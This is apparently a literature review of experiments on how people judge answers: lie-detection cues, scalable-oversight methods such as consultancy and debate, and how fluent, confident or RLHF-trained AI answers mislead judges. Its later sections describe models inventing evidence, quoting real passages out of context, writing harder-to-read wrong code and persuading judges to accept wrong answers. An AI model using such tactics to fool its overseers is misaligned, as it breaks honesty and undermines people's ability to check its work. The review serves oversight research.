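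Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 people and found a much smaller advantage. People who rated detail and followed an explicit rule for turning the rating into a verdict were right 67% of the time, compared with 64.2% for people who used four cues and 62.4% for people who rated detail without an explicit rule.

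Much of the benefit may therefore come from the rule. Of the two groups that rated only detail, the one with the rule did 4.6 points better. A fixed cut-off makes a judge treat equally detailed statements alike and prevents last-minute changes of mind. If the people with four cues had no equally clear way of combining them, the comparison between one cue and four partly measured the effect of having a rule. Four cues with a good formula might do better than one, so these studies do not show whether rubrics with many criteria harm accuracy.

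Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, tested the rule in three studies with 341 people in total. In every study, people who used the rule were more accurate than those who judged freely. Watching a video instead of reading the text did not weaken the rule, but it worked less well when truth-tellers looked away and liars kept eye contact.

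In the first of these studies, people followed the rule in about 95% of cases. If they followed it as often in the others, the misleading eye contact must have affected their ratings of detail, because the rule bases the judgment only on those ratings. A judge who scores a single criterion can still let an irrelevant impression change the score.

### Choosing the cue or changing the pace

The experiments suggest that what judges attend to matters more than how fast they think. Moi and Shanks varied whether people deliberated, and accuracy hardly changed. In Verschuere and colleagues' seventh study, two groups watched videos and used the same scale, one to rate detail and the other to rate eye contact. Only the ratings of detail clearly separated truths from lies.

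The single-cue rule is simple, but it is closer to explicit analysis than to intuition. People took about a minute to rate the detail of a transcript, and they were applying a stated criterion. Those who could use any cue they liked judged intuitively, and they did no better than chance. Explicit analysis therefore helped, as long as someone had chosen a good criterion in advance.

A study by Vrij and colleagues (2004), *Rapid judgements in Assessing Verbal and Nonverbal Cues*, points to a similar conclusion using a different approach. Five observers watched 52 clips and quickly rated specific cues, including several kinds of detail, before deciding who was lying. They were right 74% of the time, although five people are too few to support a precise figure. Because they worked quickly and used several cues, neither slow thought nor reliance on a single cue is essential.

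Attention to the right cues also matters in training. Sporer and Ulatowska cite a meta-analysis in which training people to assess what speakers said improved lie detection much more (effect size 0.73) than training them to watch how speakers behaved (0.24). They add that using verbal cues reliably usually takes careful reading and intensive training, so some deliberation is hard to avoid when the useful evidence is in the words.

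The researchers in these experiments told judges which cue to use, drawing on decades of studies in which researchers knew who had lied. The results therefore don't show that judges can find the right cue by thinking about it. Street and Vadillo's objection to indirect questions also applies to the single-cue rule. The rule's success shows that detail is a good cue for certain statements, but not that the people rating it have a hidden talent for detecting lies. This is hardly a drawback for someone designing a rating procedure, since a developer can also test cues before giving them to raters.

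### Detail in AI answers

None of these experiments used statements written by AI, so they can't settle whether a similar rule would help someone judge a chatbot's answer. Detail itself looks like a bad cue for that purpose. Lob and colleagues give two reasons why it works for people. Someone who lived through an event has more to remember about it than someone inventing it, and liars avoid specifics that could expose them. Neither reason applies to a language model, which can attach names, dates and figures to a false claim as easily as to a true one.

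Verschuere and colleagues warn that the rule may fail even with human liars. The people in their studies were told to lie, and liars with more at stake might add detail to be believed. The researchers also expect other situations, such as judging fake news, to require different cues.

Using their rule, the interviewers accepted 91% of truths and 33% of lies. If the lies had been as detailed as the truths, the same rule would have accepted 91% of both, and accuracy would have fallen from 79% to about 50%. The interviewers would have had no way of noticing, because each statement would still have looked convincing. If raters of AI answers reward detail, training will tend to produce more detailed answers whether or not they are right, so a cue that was valid for one model could become useless for the next.

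An AI answer can also be wrong without any attempt to deceive. An answer that is simply mistaken has no obvious counterpart to the signs of strain or reluctance in a human liar.

The method used to find the rule is more likely to carry over to AI outputs than the rule itself. A developer could collect answers already known to be right or wrong, measure which feature best separates them, and give raters that feature with a fixed cut-off. The developer would need to repeat the test for each new model and type of question.

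Verifiability may be a better starting point than detail, but raters of AI answers would have to use it differently. In Verschuere and colleagues' studies, people judged whether a camera, a document or a witness could confirm an account, without checking any of them. This worked because liars had mentioned fewer such things. An AI answer can cite a paper that does not exist, so its rater has to open the source.

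## Experiments in which judges question, research or discuss an AI's answer

A judge who doubts an AI's answer can question the AI, look the matter up, hear the case for a different answer or ask someone else. Any of these may provide evidence that the answer alone lacks. In most experiments of this kind, people ended up more accurate than they started. But when the AI was usually right, they often did no better than if they had accepted everything it told them.

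### Questioning the AI

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the result that first made questioning look promising. Non-experts used a model, without expert help, on tasks it does better than most people but worse than experts. Researchers call this design sandwiching because the model's ability falls between the two groups'. One task used multiple-choice exam questions, many of which required specialist knowledge. The other used questions about a 5,000-word story, with a five-minute limit that left no time to read it all.

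In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The experiment had only five people on each task and 100 questions. The researchers then dropped one person from each task, leaving eight in total, for doing too well without help (84% on the exam questions, compared with 57% for the others). Dropping them fits the design, since someone who outscores the model hardly needs it.

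The participants said they had cross-examined the model by asking it for specific facts, or by clearing the conversation and asking the question again in another form to see whether the answer changed. If this explained their success, it would be good evidence that deliberation helps judges.

Recchia and colleagues found in the transcripts that people sent more messages on the exam questions when they ended with a wrong answer (5.6 on average) than when they ended with the right one (4.5). In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. People who cleared the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages.

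Question difficulty probably explains most of the link between long conversations and errors. Someone who already knows the answer has no reason to ask, so the conversations with no messages must consist largely of easy questions. The same problem made slow medical diagnoses look worse than fast ones. The story questions support this explanation, because nobody could know their answers in advance and the number of messages had no relation to accuracy. Long conversations might still do some harm, for example if people keep asking until the model's replies lead them to abandon a correct answer. Researchers would have to vary the permitted length at random to find out.

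Whichever explanation is right, the transcripts suggest that people may have beaten the model without being good at judging its answers. They could have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers, and the model is right on 75% of those questions and 58% of the others. The model alone scores about 65%. The person alone, guessing among four options when unsure, scores 55%. By copying the model only when unsure, the person scores about 75%, ten points above the model. This advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to handle.

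For their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked without using the internet, and answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. The instructions recommended cross-examining strategies from an earlier experiment and warned that the model was right most of the time but not always. When asked directly, the model had been right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

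Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was significantly below the model's 75%. According to the published counts, they correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong. For an overall score of 71%, they must also have rejected about 103 of its 576 right answers, which outweighed that gain.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to see how participants had avoided the model's error. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time. Another 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, an outside source or no useful information. In the remaining 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Skilled questioning therefore caught at most about a fifth of the model's errors. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and a newer model whose wrong answers are consistent would give questioners fewer contradictions to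 find.

Before the conversation, half of the participants also read an argument for each answer, both written by the model. Their overall accuracy was not reliably higher than the other group's, but they were clearly more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer during the conversation. The odds they gave it roughly tripled, while the other group's odds grew fivefold.

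Recchia and colleagues found no sign that these participants also rejected more of the model's correct answers, so greater caution alone doesn't explain the gain. This is a hopeful result for showing both sides, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and each participant saw only one question that the model got wrong.

### Researching the answer online

The second study gave people much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. For each question, they used a slider to rate how likely they thought each answer was before seeing GPT-4's answer and explanation, after reading them, and again after searching the web for about 20 minutes without using any AI system. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

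Half of the freelancers also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. This guidance did not help, as the group with it scored 73% and the group without it 74%. In the first wave of 67 people, those with guidance did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave of 39 people, who earned an extra $15 for most questions they got right, so it may have been due to chance or to the first wave's weaker incentives.

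The guidance was mediocre. Recchia and colleagues asked experts to assess it for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong. The experts thought only 39% of the suggestions, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A judge who asks a model how to check a wrong answer may therefore get guidance that doesn't help them find the mistake.

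The slider shows how the research affected people's confidence. The percentages below are approximate because they are converted from the published averages and regression results.

| Typical confidence in the correct answer | Before seeing GPT-4's answer | After reading it | After 20 minutes of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | 53% | 63% | 79% |
| With guidance | 54% | 64% | 76% |

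Researching GPT-4's answers changed people's judgments more than reading them did, and on average the change was in the right direction. But most of the answers were right, so trusting every answer a little more would also have moved people in the right direction on average.

Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer kept rising as they researched it, even when the answer was wrong. For the group without guidance, the published results imply that someone who began undecided would end up about 88% sure of a right answer and 78% sure of a wrong one. That gap means the research had some value. But someone who did no research and knew only that GPT-4 was right three quarters of the time would have been 75% sure of the wrong answer, so twenty minutes of checking left people no more doubtful than if they had relied on that figure alone.

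Ten other people answered the same questions using only web searches, with nothing from GPT-4. They averaged 73%, about the same as the people who started with GPT-4's answer. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone among the 106, and two others scored 50% and 58%. With so few people, the group's average could easily be off by about eight points, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to this group at random. The result is still striking, because people with both GPT-4's answer and the web should have had an advantage over people with only one of them.

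One possible reason is that the freelancers' research was not independent of the answer they were checking. If a researcher who had not seen GPT-4's answer were right 73% of the time and made mistakes unrelated to GPT-4's, the two would agree on about 62% of questions, and their shared answer would be right 89% of the time. When they disagreed, GPT-4 would be right only slightly more than half the time, so a developer would know to send those questions to an expert. Agreement and disagreement are less informative when the research starts from GPT-4's answer, which is one argument for having judges answer before they see the AI's answer.

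### Confirmation bias and automation bias

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. Here, judges protect their belief that the AI is probably right. The researchers distinguish this from automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. A judge with automation bias may accept the answer without checking, while one with confirmation bias may check for 20 minutes and treat every supporting detail as evidence that the answer is right.

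The freelancers' accounts fit this description. One explained a wrong verdict by writing, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another found nothing online that specifically disputed the AI's answer and concluded that it must be right. A third admitted understanding little of the legal material and sided with the AI because it was right more often than not.

Some of this is reasonable. Failing to find a contradiction is evidence for the AI's answer if the judge would have recognised one. A lawyer who searches for an exception to a rule and finds none has good reason to be more confident. Someone who doesn't know the law might read a page that contradicts the AI and not notice, so the same failed search should raise their confidence much less. It is still sensible for them to follow a source that is usually right, but it is a mistake to treat their search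 as a good test of the answer.

The study also can't show how much of the rise came from knowing GPT-4's answer, because nobody researched the same questions after reading the opposite answer. But the result fits the prediction that people use extra thought to justify a first impression, which here came from the AI.

### A single adviser who may be wrong

In a set-up called consultancy, one AI argues for one answer and a judge decides whether to believe it. The experimenter usually tells the AI which answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure, since one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. But a chatbot normally picks its own answer, so it may be right far more than half the time. Consultancy in which the AI picks its own answer is called open consultancy,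 and both studies by Recchia and colleagues used a form of it.

A more capable consultant can make judges less accurate. When the consultant is right half the time,

accuracy = ½ × (share of right answers accepted) + ½ × (share of wrong answers rejected)

Recchia and colleagues report that judges in Khan and colleagues (2024) agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and were less accurate as a result. Suppose a consultant is right half the time, and judges accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 70%. A more persuasive consultant might raise these figures to 95% and 75%. Accuracy would then fall to 60%, because judges would accept a few more right answers but many more wrong ones. If they believed everything the consultant said, their accuracy would be 50%.

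The best recent data on human judges come from Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In each of 448 sessions, a judge gave a verdict, discussed the claim with GPT-4o for three rounds, and then gave a final verdict. GPT-4o had sources to cite. The judges' accuracy fell from 61.4% before the discussion to 60.0% after it.

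That small change is the net result of large shifts in both directions. In the 140 sessions where the judge began with the right verdict and GPT-4o argued against it, only 49% of judges were still right at the end. When the judge began with a wrong verdict and GPT-4o argued for the truth, 75% switched to the right one. Accuracy fell most among judges with mainstream views, from 63.4% to about 56%, while sceptics improved from 59.3% to 64.3%.

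The published counts also allow a comparison with the first study by Recchia and colleagues.

| | AI right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 75% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 49% | 84% | 63% | 60% |

The two experiments differed in subject matter, models and participants, but people accepted right answers at almost the same rate in both, and the same was true of wrong answers. These rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 or 0.7. The 11-point gap in accuracy comes almost entirely from how often the AI was right. The match between two experiments may be a coincidence, but the table suggests that a few minutes of conversation with an AI gives non-experts only a modest ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and that much of their accuracy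 depends on how often the AI is right.

### Hearing both sides

Debate is the best-known proposal for reducing this dependence. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that each debater would expose the other's errors, since lying convincingly should be harder than refuting a lie. The first results with human judges were discouraging.

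In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long text write a convincing argument for a right answer and another for a wrong one. Judges who had not read the whole text did no better with the arguments than without them. The researchers then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and judges again performed about the same with or without the arguments.

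Results improved when debaters could read a source text that the judge could not see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Michael and colleagues (2023) found debate beat consultancy under those conditions. Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive increased the benefit. Persuasiveness had the opposite effect in consultancy, presumably because a persuasive liar there faced no equally persuasive opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many errors in the human consultancies run by Michael and colleagues happened because the consultant kept the relevant evidence out of view. That is much harder to do in a debate, where an opponent can quote the missing passage.

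Rahman and colleagues ran 448 debates alongside their consultancies, using the same model and the same pool of claims. In the debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, ten points above the final accuracy in consultancies. Mainstream judges and sceptics both improved by about seven points. Mainstream judges switched from a right first verdict to a wrong final one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

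Debate also improved calibration. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who answered "50%" to everything would score 0.25, so judges did worse after consultancy than if they had given that answer every time.

In the newest experiment, Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate lesser-known facts about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. They chose judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge saw only one debate, so nothing learned in one could affect judgments of another. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

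The rise of 16 points is statistically significant, but part of it reflects the low starting point. The percentages imply that only about 90 people judged debates, so 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. On its own, this experiment is stronger evidence that debate can talk people out of false beliefs than that it leaves them well informed. Taken with the larger study by Rahman and colleagues, the results make it fairly likely that debate helps human judges.

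It is less clear how useful that benefit would be for overseeing AI. In both experiments, the single adviser defended a randomly assigned answer, so always trusting it was a bad strategy. Trusting an adviser that picks its own answer and is right 90% of the time would be much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy, where the adviser picks its own answer. Neither experiment included people who simply thought about the claim for the same length of time, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering it.

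Judges' confidence after a debate gives some indication of whether they are right. Across everyone who had read a debate, Carro and colleagues found that 61.3% of verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of verdicts met that threshold. A developer could keep those and send the rest for further checking, though 75% is still poor accuracy for verdicts given with such high confidence.

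### Discussing the answer with other people

Some judges in that experiment read a debate, gave their own verdicts, and then discussed the debate in groups of two to four. A coordinator opened the discussion, encouraged everyone to take part, and closed it after three to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Carro and colleagues also calculated how often groups of judges would have been right if they had just voted. A simple majority would have been right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by each judge's confidence 65.3%. Both figures are close to the individual scores, so voting may have added little. But voting doesn't require judges to meet, and the data contain no evidence that discussion would have worked better.

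Discussion looked more useful in *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 49 freelancers read 14 three-paragraph news articles and tried to identify the one paragraph in each that GPT-2 or GPT-3.5 had written. A random guess would be right a third of the time. The freelancers first worked alone and then discussed the same articles in groups of two or three.

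| | Alone | After group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary groups | 45.8% | 54.8% |
| Groups with a chatbot that encouraged deliberation | 48.9% | 57.4% |

The chatbot asked people to explain their reasoning and made sure that everyone had a say, but it gave no hints about the answer. Groups with the chatbot talked more, considered more options and agreed more often than the other groups, but they were not reliably more accurate.

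Even the gain from ordinary discussion is hard to interpret. Everyone saw the articles a second time during the group stage, and no one reread them alone for comparison. Pooling answers would also help even if no one exchanged reasons. If three people each have a 47% chance of picking the right paragraph and make unrelated mistakes, a vote with ties broken at random would be right about 52% of the time, which would account for roughly half of the improvement.

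Still, the two experiments may differ because of how much the judges could tell each other. Someone looking for an AI-written paragraph can notice an odd phrase that the others missed, and pointing it out gives them new evidence. Judges who have all just read the same short debate have less to add. Discussion seems more likely to help when the members of a group have seen or know different things, for example if each has checked a different part of a long answer.

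### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

The more often an AI is right, the less reason its judge has to check it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether this makes people careless. He hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview for a post that required mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters received recommendations from an AI that was right about 85% of the time, some from one that was right about 75% of the time, and some from a perfect AI. Others had no AI. Recruiters with an AI knew how accurate it was and had practised with it.

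Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate spent longer on each application, opened more of its sections and followed the AI's recommendations less often than recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate. Dell'Acqua found that the recruiters with the less accurate AI also made more accurate judgments, and concluded that a company may get better decisions by giving its staff a worse AI.

The evidence that recruiters put in more effort is stronger than the evidence that they made better decisions. The difference in accuracy was significant only on a ten-point scale that gave extra credit for confidence in right decisions. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the published regressions that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one.

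Collins draws the opposite conclusion from these numbers. Recruiters who had accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time, more than ten points above what they achieved by intervening. They may have been less careful, but they lost those points by overruling the AI too often. Dell'Acqua's theoretical argument for using worse AI assumes that a person who makes the effort always finds the right answer. The recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own, so effort could help them much less than it does in the theory.

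Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the worse one as performing "well" and making "some". Recruiters may have reacted to those words instead of to the percentages.

Most of the advantage of the worse AI came from experienced recruiters. They were more inclined to rely on their own judgment, and did better than less experienced recruiters when the AI was right 75% of the time, but worse when it was right 85% of the time or always.

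## Experiments on confident and well-written wrong answers

Judges who question or research an AI's answer usually start from its text, which may be just as clear and confident when the answer is wrong. To find out how much the writing sways judges, researchers vary the style of answers they know to be right or wrong, or compare how often judges accept wrong answers written in different ways.

### How ease of reading can pass for truth

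Processing fluency is how easily a person reads or understands something. Short sentences, familiar words, a tidy layout and having seen the text before all increase it. People notice that a statement is easy to understand but often don't notice why, so they may treat the ease as a sign that the statement is true. An assured tone is a separate cue, since a dense legal paragraph can sound certain without being easy to read.

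Confidence and fluent writing can each be a useful cue to correctness in some settings. Suppose a human adviser answers half of all questions correctly, and writes fluently in 90% of the right answers but only 45% of the wrong ones, because it is hard to explain clearly what one doesn't understand. A fluent answer from this adviser is right two thirds of the time. Suppose a language model also answers half of the questions correctly, but writes fluently in 98% of its answers, whether right or wrong. Its fluent answers are right only half the time, so a judge who trusts them as much as the adviser's will be about 17 percentage points too confident.

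Thinking for longer may not remove the effect. Rereading makes a text more familiar, and people tend to rate statements they have seen before as truer. A judge who rereads a paragraph without checking its claims could become more convinced by it.

### Tone, agreement and length

The first experiments on these effects in AI answers date from 2023 and used models that are now long out of date. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo) found that raters missed more errors when an answer had an assertive tone. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues) found that people sometimes preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with a user's mistaken belief over a correct one. However, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model in Sharma's human study had been explicitly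 told to deceive people. The study therefore shows that such answers can fool people, but not that ordinary training produces them.

Length has a similar effect. Wen and colleagues cite Kabir and colleagues as evidence that people approve flawed answers when the answers are long. They also cite Singhal and colleagues, who trained a model on a reward learned from votes on a question-and-answer site and got longer answers of lower quality.

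In a more recent study, *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers but not their accuracy. Misplaced confidence can make a judge's probability estimates worse even if no verdict changes. For example, if 75% of the answers are right and longer explanations raise a judge's confidence from 75% to 90%, the judge's Brier score worsens from 0.19 to 0.21.

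### Training a model on judges' approval

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing when nobody intends it to. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For 250 questions of each kind, people then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

On the reading task, the model chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 freelancers, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or students. They could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own test cases.

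The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each using a different reward model. One had learned from human judgments of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Arena.

| | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgments of similar arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
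| Programming | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task with the first reward model, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The models barely improved at the tasks.

Greater leniency alone does not explain the judges' extra errors. Approvals of programs rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4. Since approving a right output lowers the error rate, almost all of the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. On the reading task with the first reward model, approvals rose by only 6 points but errors rose by 15.6. If the model's accuracy stayed the same, the judges accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 outputs and rejected about 5 more right ones, so they had become worse at telling right from wrong. Their error rate reached 58.5%, compared with the 50% expected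 from random guessing.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the decline. On the reading task, the judges used the full three minutes on answers from before and after the model's training. The programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the task and reward model, so a few gullible people didn't produce the result.

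Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which judges easily caught. After training, its arguments were more consistent. They still contained invented evidence, but it was more relevant and included convincing statistics. The model also picked out real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer. The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer small named functions to help a reader follow the logic, and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that judges looked for first.

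Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness, and the wrong answers from those models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than further training alone, taught the models to be convincing.

### The critique and the reply

The study is often cited for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the result may come from serious bugs in the training. They had planned to build on the work, but began looking for faults when their own copy of the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

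They found that the training code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the stories averaged about 5,000. The model therefore had to answer most questions without having seen the relevant part of the story. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. Under those conditions, a model can do little except guess and make its guess persuasive.

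Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena-based reward, this time giving both models the full story. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose with its reward, whereas in the original setting it had fallen slightly as the reward rose. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but still did not fall during training. The shortened stories may therefore produce the original pattern only in combination with the older model or the lack of reasoning.

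The critique is limited because it repaired only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. A model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more convincing, and only human judges could show whether that happened here. Chandna and colleagues also found that the code for the programming experiment cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result.

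In their reply, Wen and colleagues say that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones even if the leading laboratories can. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate supervisors who have no time to check a long source. They now describe the trained model as a "model organism", a model that researchers create to study a problem, and say it is debatable how unintended its behavior was.

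The second argument is stronger. Supervisors often do lack the time or knowledge to check an answer against its source, and a reward model trained on their verdicts will inherit that weakness. But a developer who noticed that a model could not see the text it was answering questions about would fix the problem. The reading results are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

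These experiments are better evidence about judges than about why the models wrote as they did. Judges accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers even though they had the source available. But they had only three minutes, and a story of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed. Their failure is therefore weak evidence of what they would have done with enough time to read the whole story.

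### Recommendations with and without reasons

A written explanation may persuade a judge even when it comes with a recommendation instead of an answer. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations led people to accept more wrong recommendations from an AI without improving the joint performance of the people and the AI. Shymanski and colleagues reported in 2025 that users were as satisfied with "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but offer no useful information, as with explanations they could act on.

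The largest test with written reasons from a language model took place in a real competition. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology program that funds social ventures. They asked 72 experts and 156 students and recent graduates to screen 48 proposals for improving access to health care. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation from GPT-4 without reasons, or the same recommendation with written reasons. Together they made 3,002 decisions.

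Screeners had to reject a proposal if it failed any of five criteria. The staff regarded three as factual, such as whether a prototype existed, and two as matters of judgment, such as whether the proposal was good enough for a full review. The researchers set GPT-4's threshold to reject more than half of the 48 proposals, and it recommended passing 20.

| Share of proposals that screeners passed | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
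|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 recommended passing | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4 recommended rejection on factual criteria | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4 recommended rejection on matters of judgment | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |
| All proposals | 68% | 62% | 57% |

The written reasons made a clear difference only when GPT-4 recommended rejection on a matter of judgment, and experts were about as susceptible there as the other screeners. One explanation is that a screener can check whether a proposal has a prototype, but has nothing definite to compare with a paragraph about its overall quality. GPT-4 also wrote about 200 words on each criterion, so reading all five explanations would take over four minutes, while the screen showed a countdown of two and a half minutes. Screeners spent about as long on each proposal in every condition, so any time they spent reading the explanations left less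 time for the proposal itself.

### Did the reasons improve the choices?

There is no answer key for which inventions are promising, so Lane and colleagues had separate judges rate the proposals. If screeners choose well, the proposals they pass should have higher ratings than those they reject. The table shows this difference, calculated from the published regressions.

| Rating gap between passed and rejected proposals | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
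|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the competition's aim | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both kinds of AI help widened the gap. The recommendation without reasons did slightly better on three of the four ratings, but with only 48 proposals, such small differences could easily be due to chance. Adding reasons made screeners more likely to follow the AI but didn't make their choices detectably better.

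Accounts of the experiment differ on whether people given the AI's written explanations still did better than people with no AI. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that they did, but also reports signs that explanations led people to reject promising but unconventional ideas. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a less favorable version, in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions, and explanations substantially increased the number of proposals that screeners rejected but an expert panel would have passed. In all versions, explanations increased compliance and did not improve on the bare recommendations.

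Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks as a sign of how closely people examined each proposal. They report that more engaged screeners were more likely to overrule GPT-4 when it gave reasons for a factual rejection, but their regression doesn't support this. People who clicked more still rejected more of these proposals, although the link was weaker than among people without AI. Clicks are also poor evidence of cause and effect, because someone who already doubts a recommendation has a reason to look for more information.

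Medicine may have the same problem. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care doctors and laypeople judged images with an AI's help. Adding explanations to the AI's recommendations could do more harm than good in some situations.

### Recognising AI writing

People also rely on misleading features of style when they try to tell whether an AI wrote a text. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) found that people took first-person pronouns and contractions as signs of a human author. Thinking harder about these cues would not help, because a language model can easily produce both.

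Experience seems to help. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing were much better at recognising AI-generated text (*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*). This fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, because someone who uses a chatbot every day sees a lot of text they know an AI wrote and can learn what it has in common.

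Professional raters also read AI text all day, so they may become good at recognising its style. But they already know an AI wrote the answer, and they can't tell from its style whether it is true.

### When closer reading exposes a false answer

A careful reader who doesn't know the subject can still catch some errors from the answer alone, such as an argument that contradicts itself or a calculation that doesn't add up. The models that Wen and colleagues studied made fewer of these errors after training, so readers could catch fewer errors this way.

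Other errors show up only when the judge compares the answer with something outside it. A judge can expose an invented quotation in seconds by searching the story for it, but that search won't reveal that the model has taken a real quotation out of context. To catch that, the judge has to read the surrounding passage or look for evidence against the answer.

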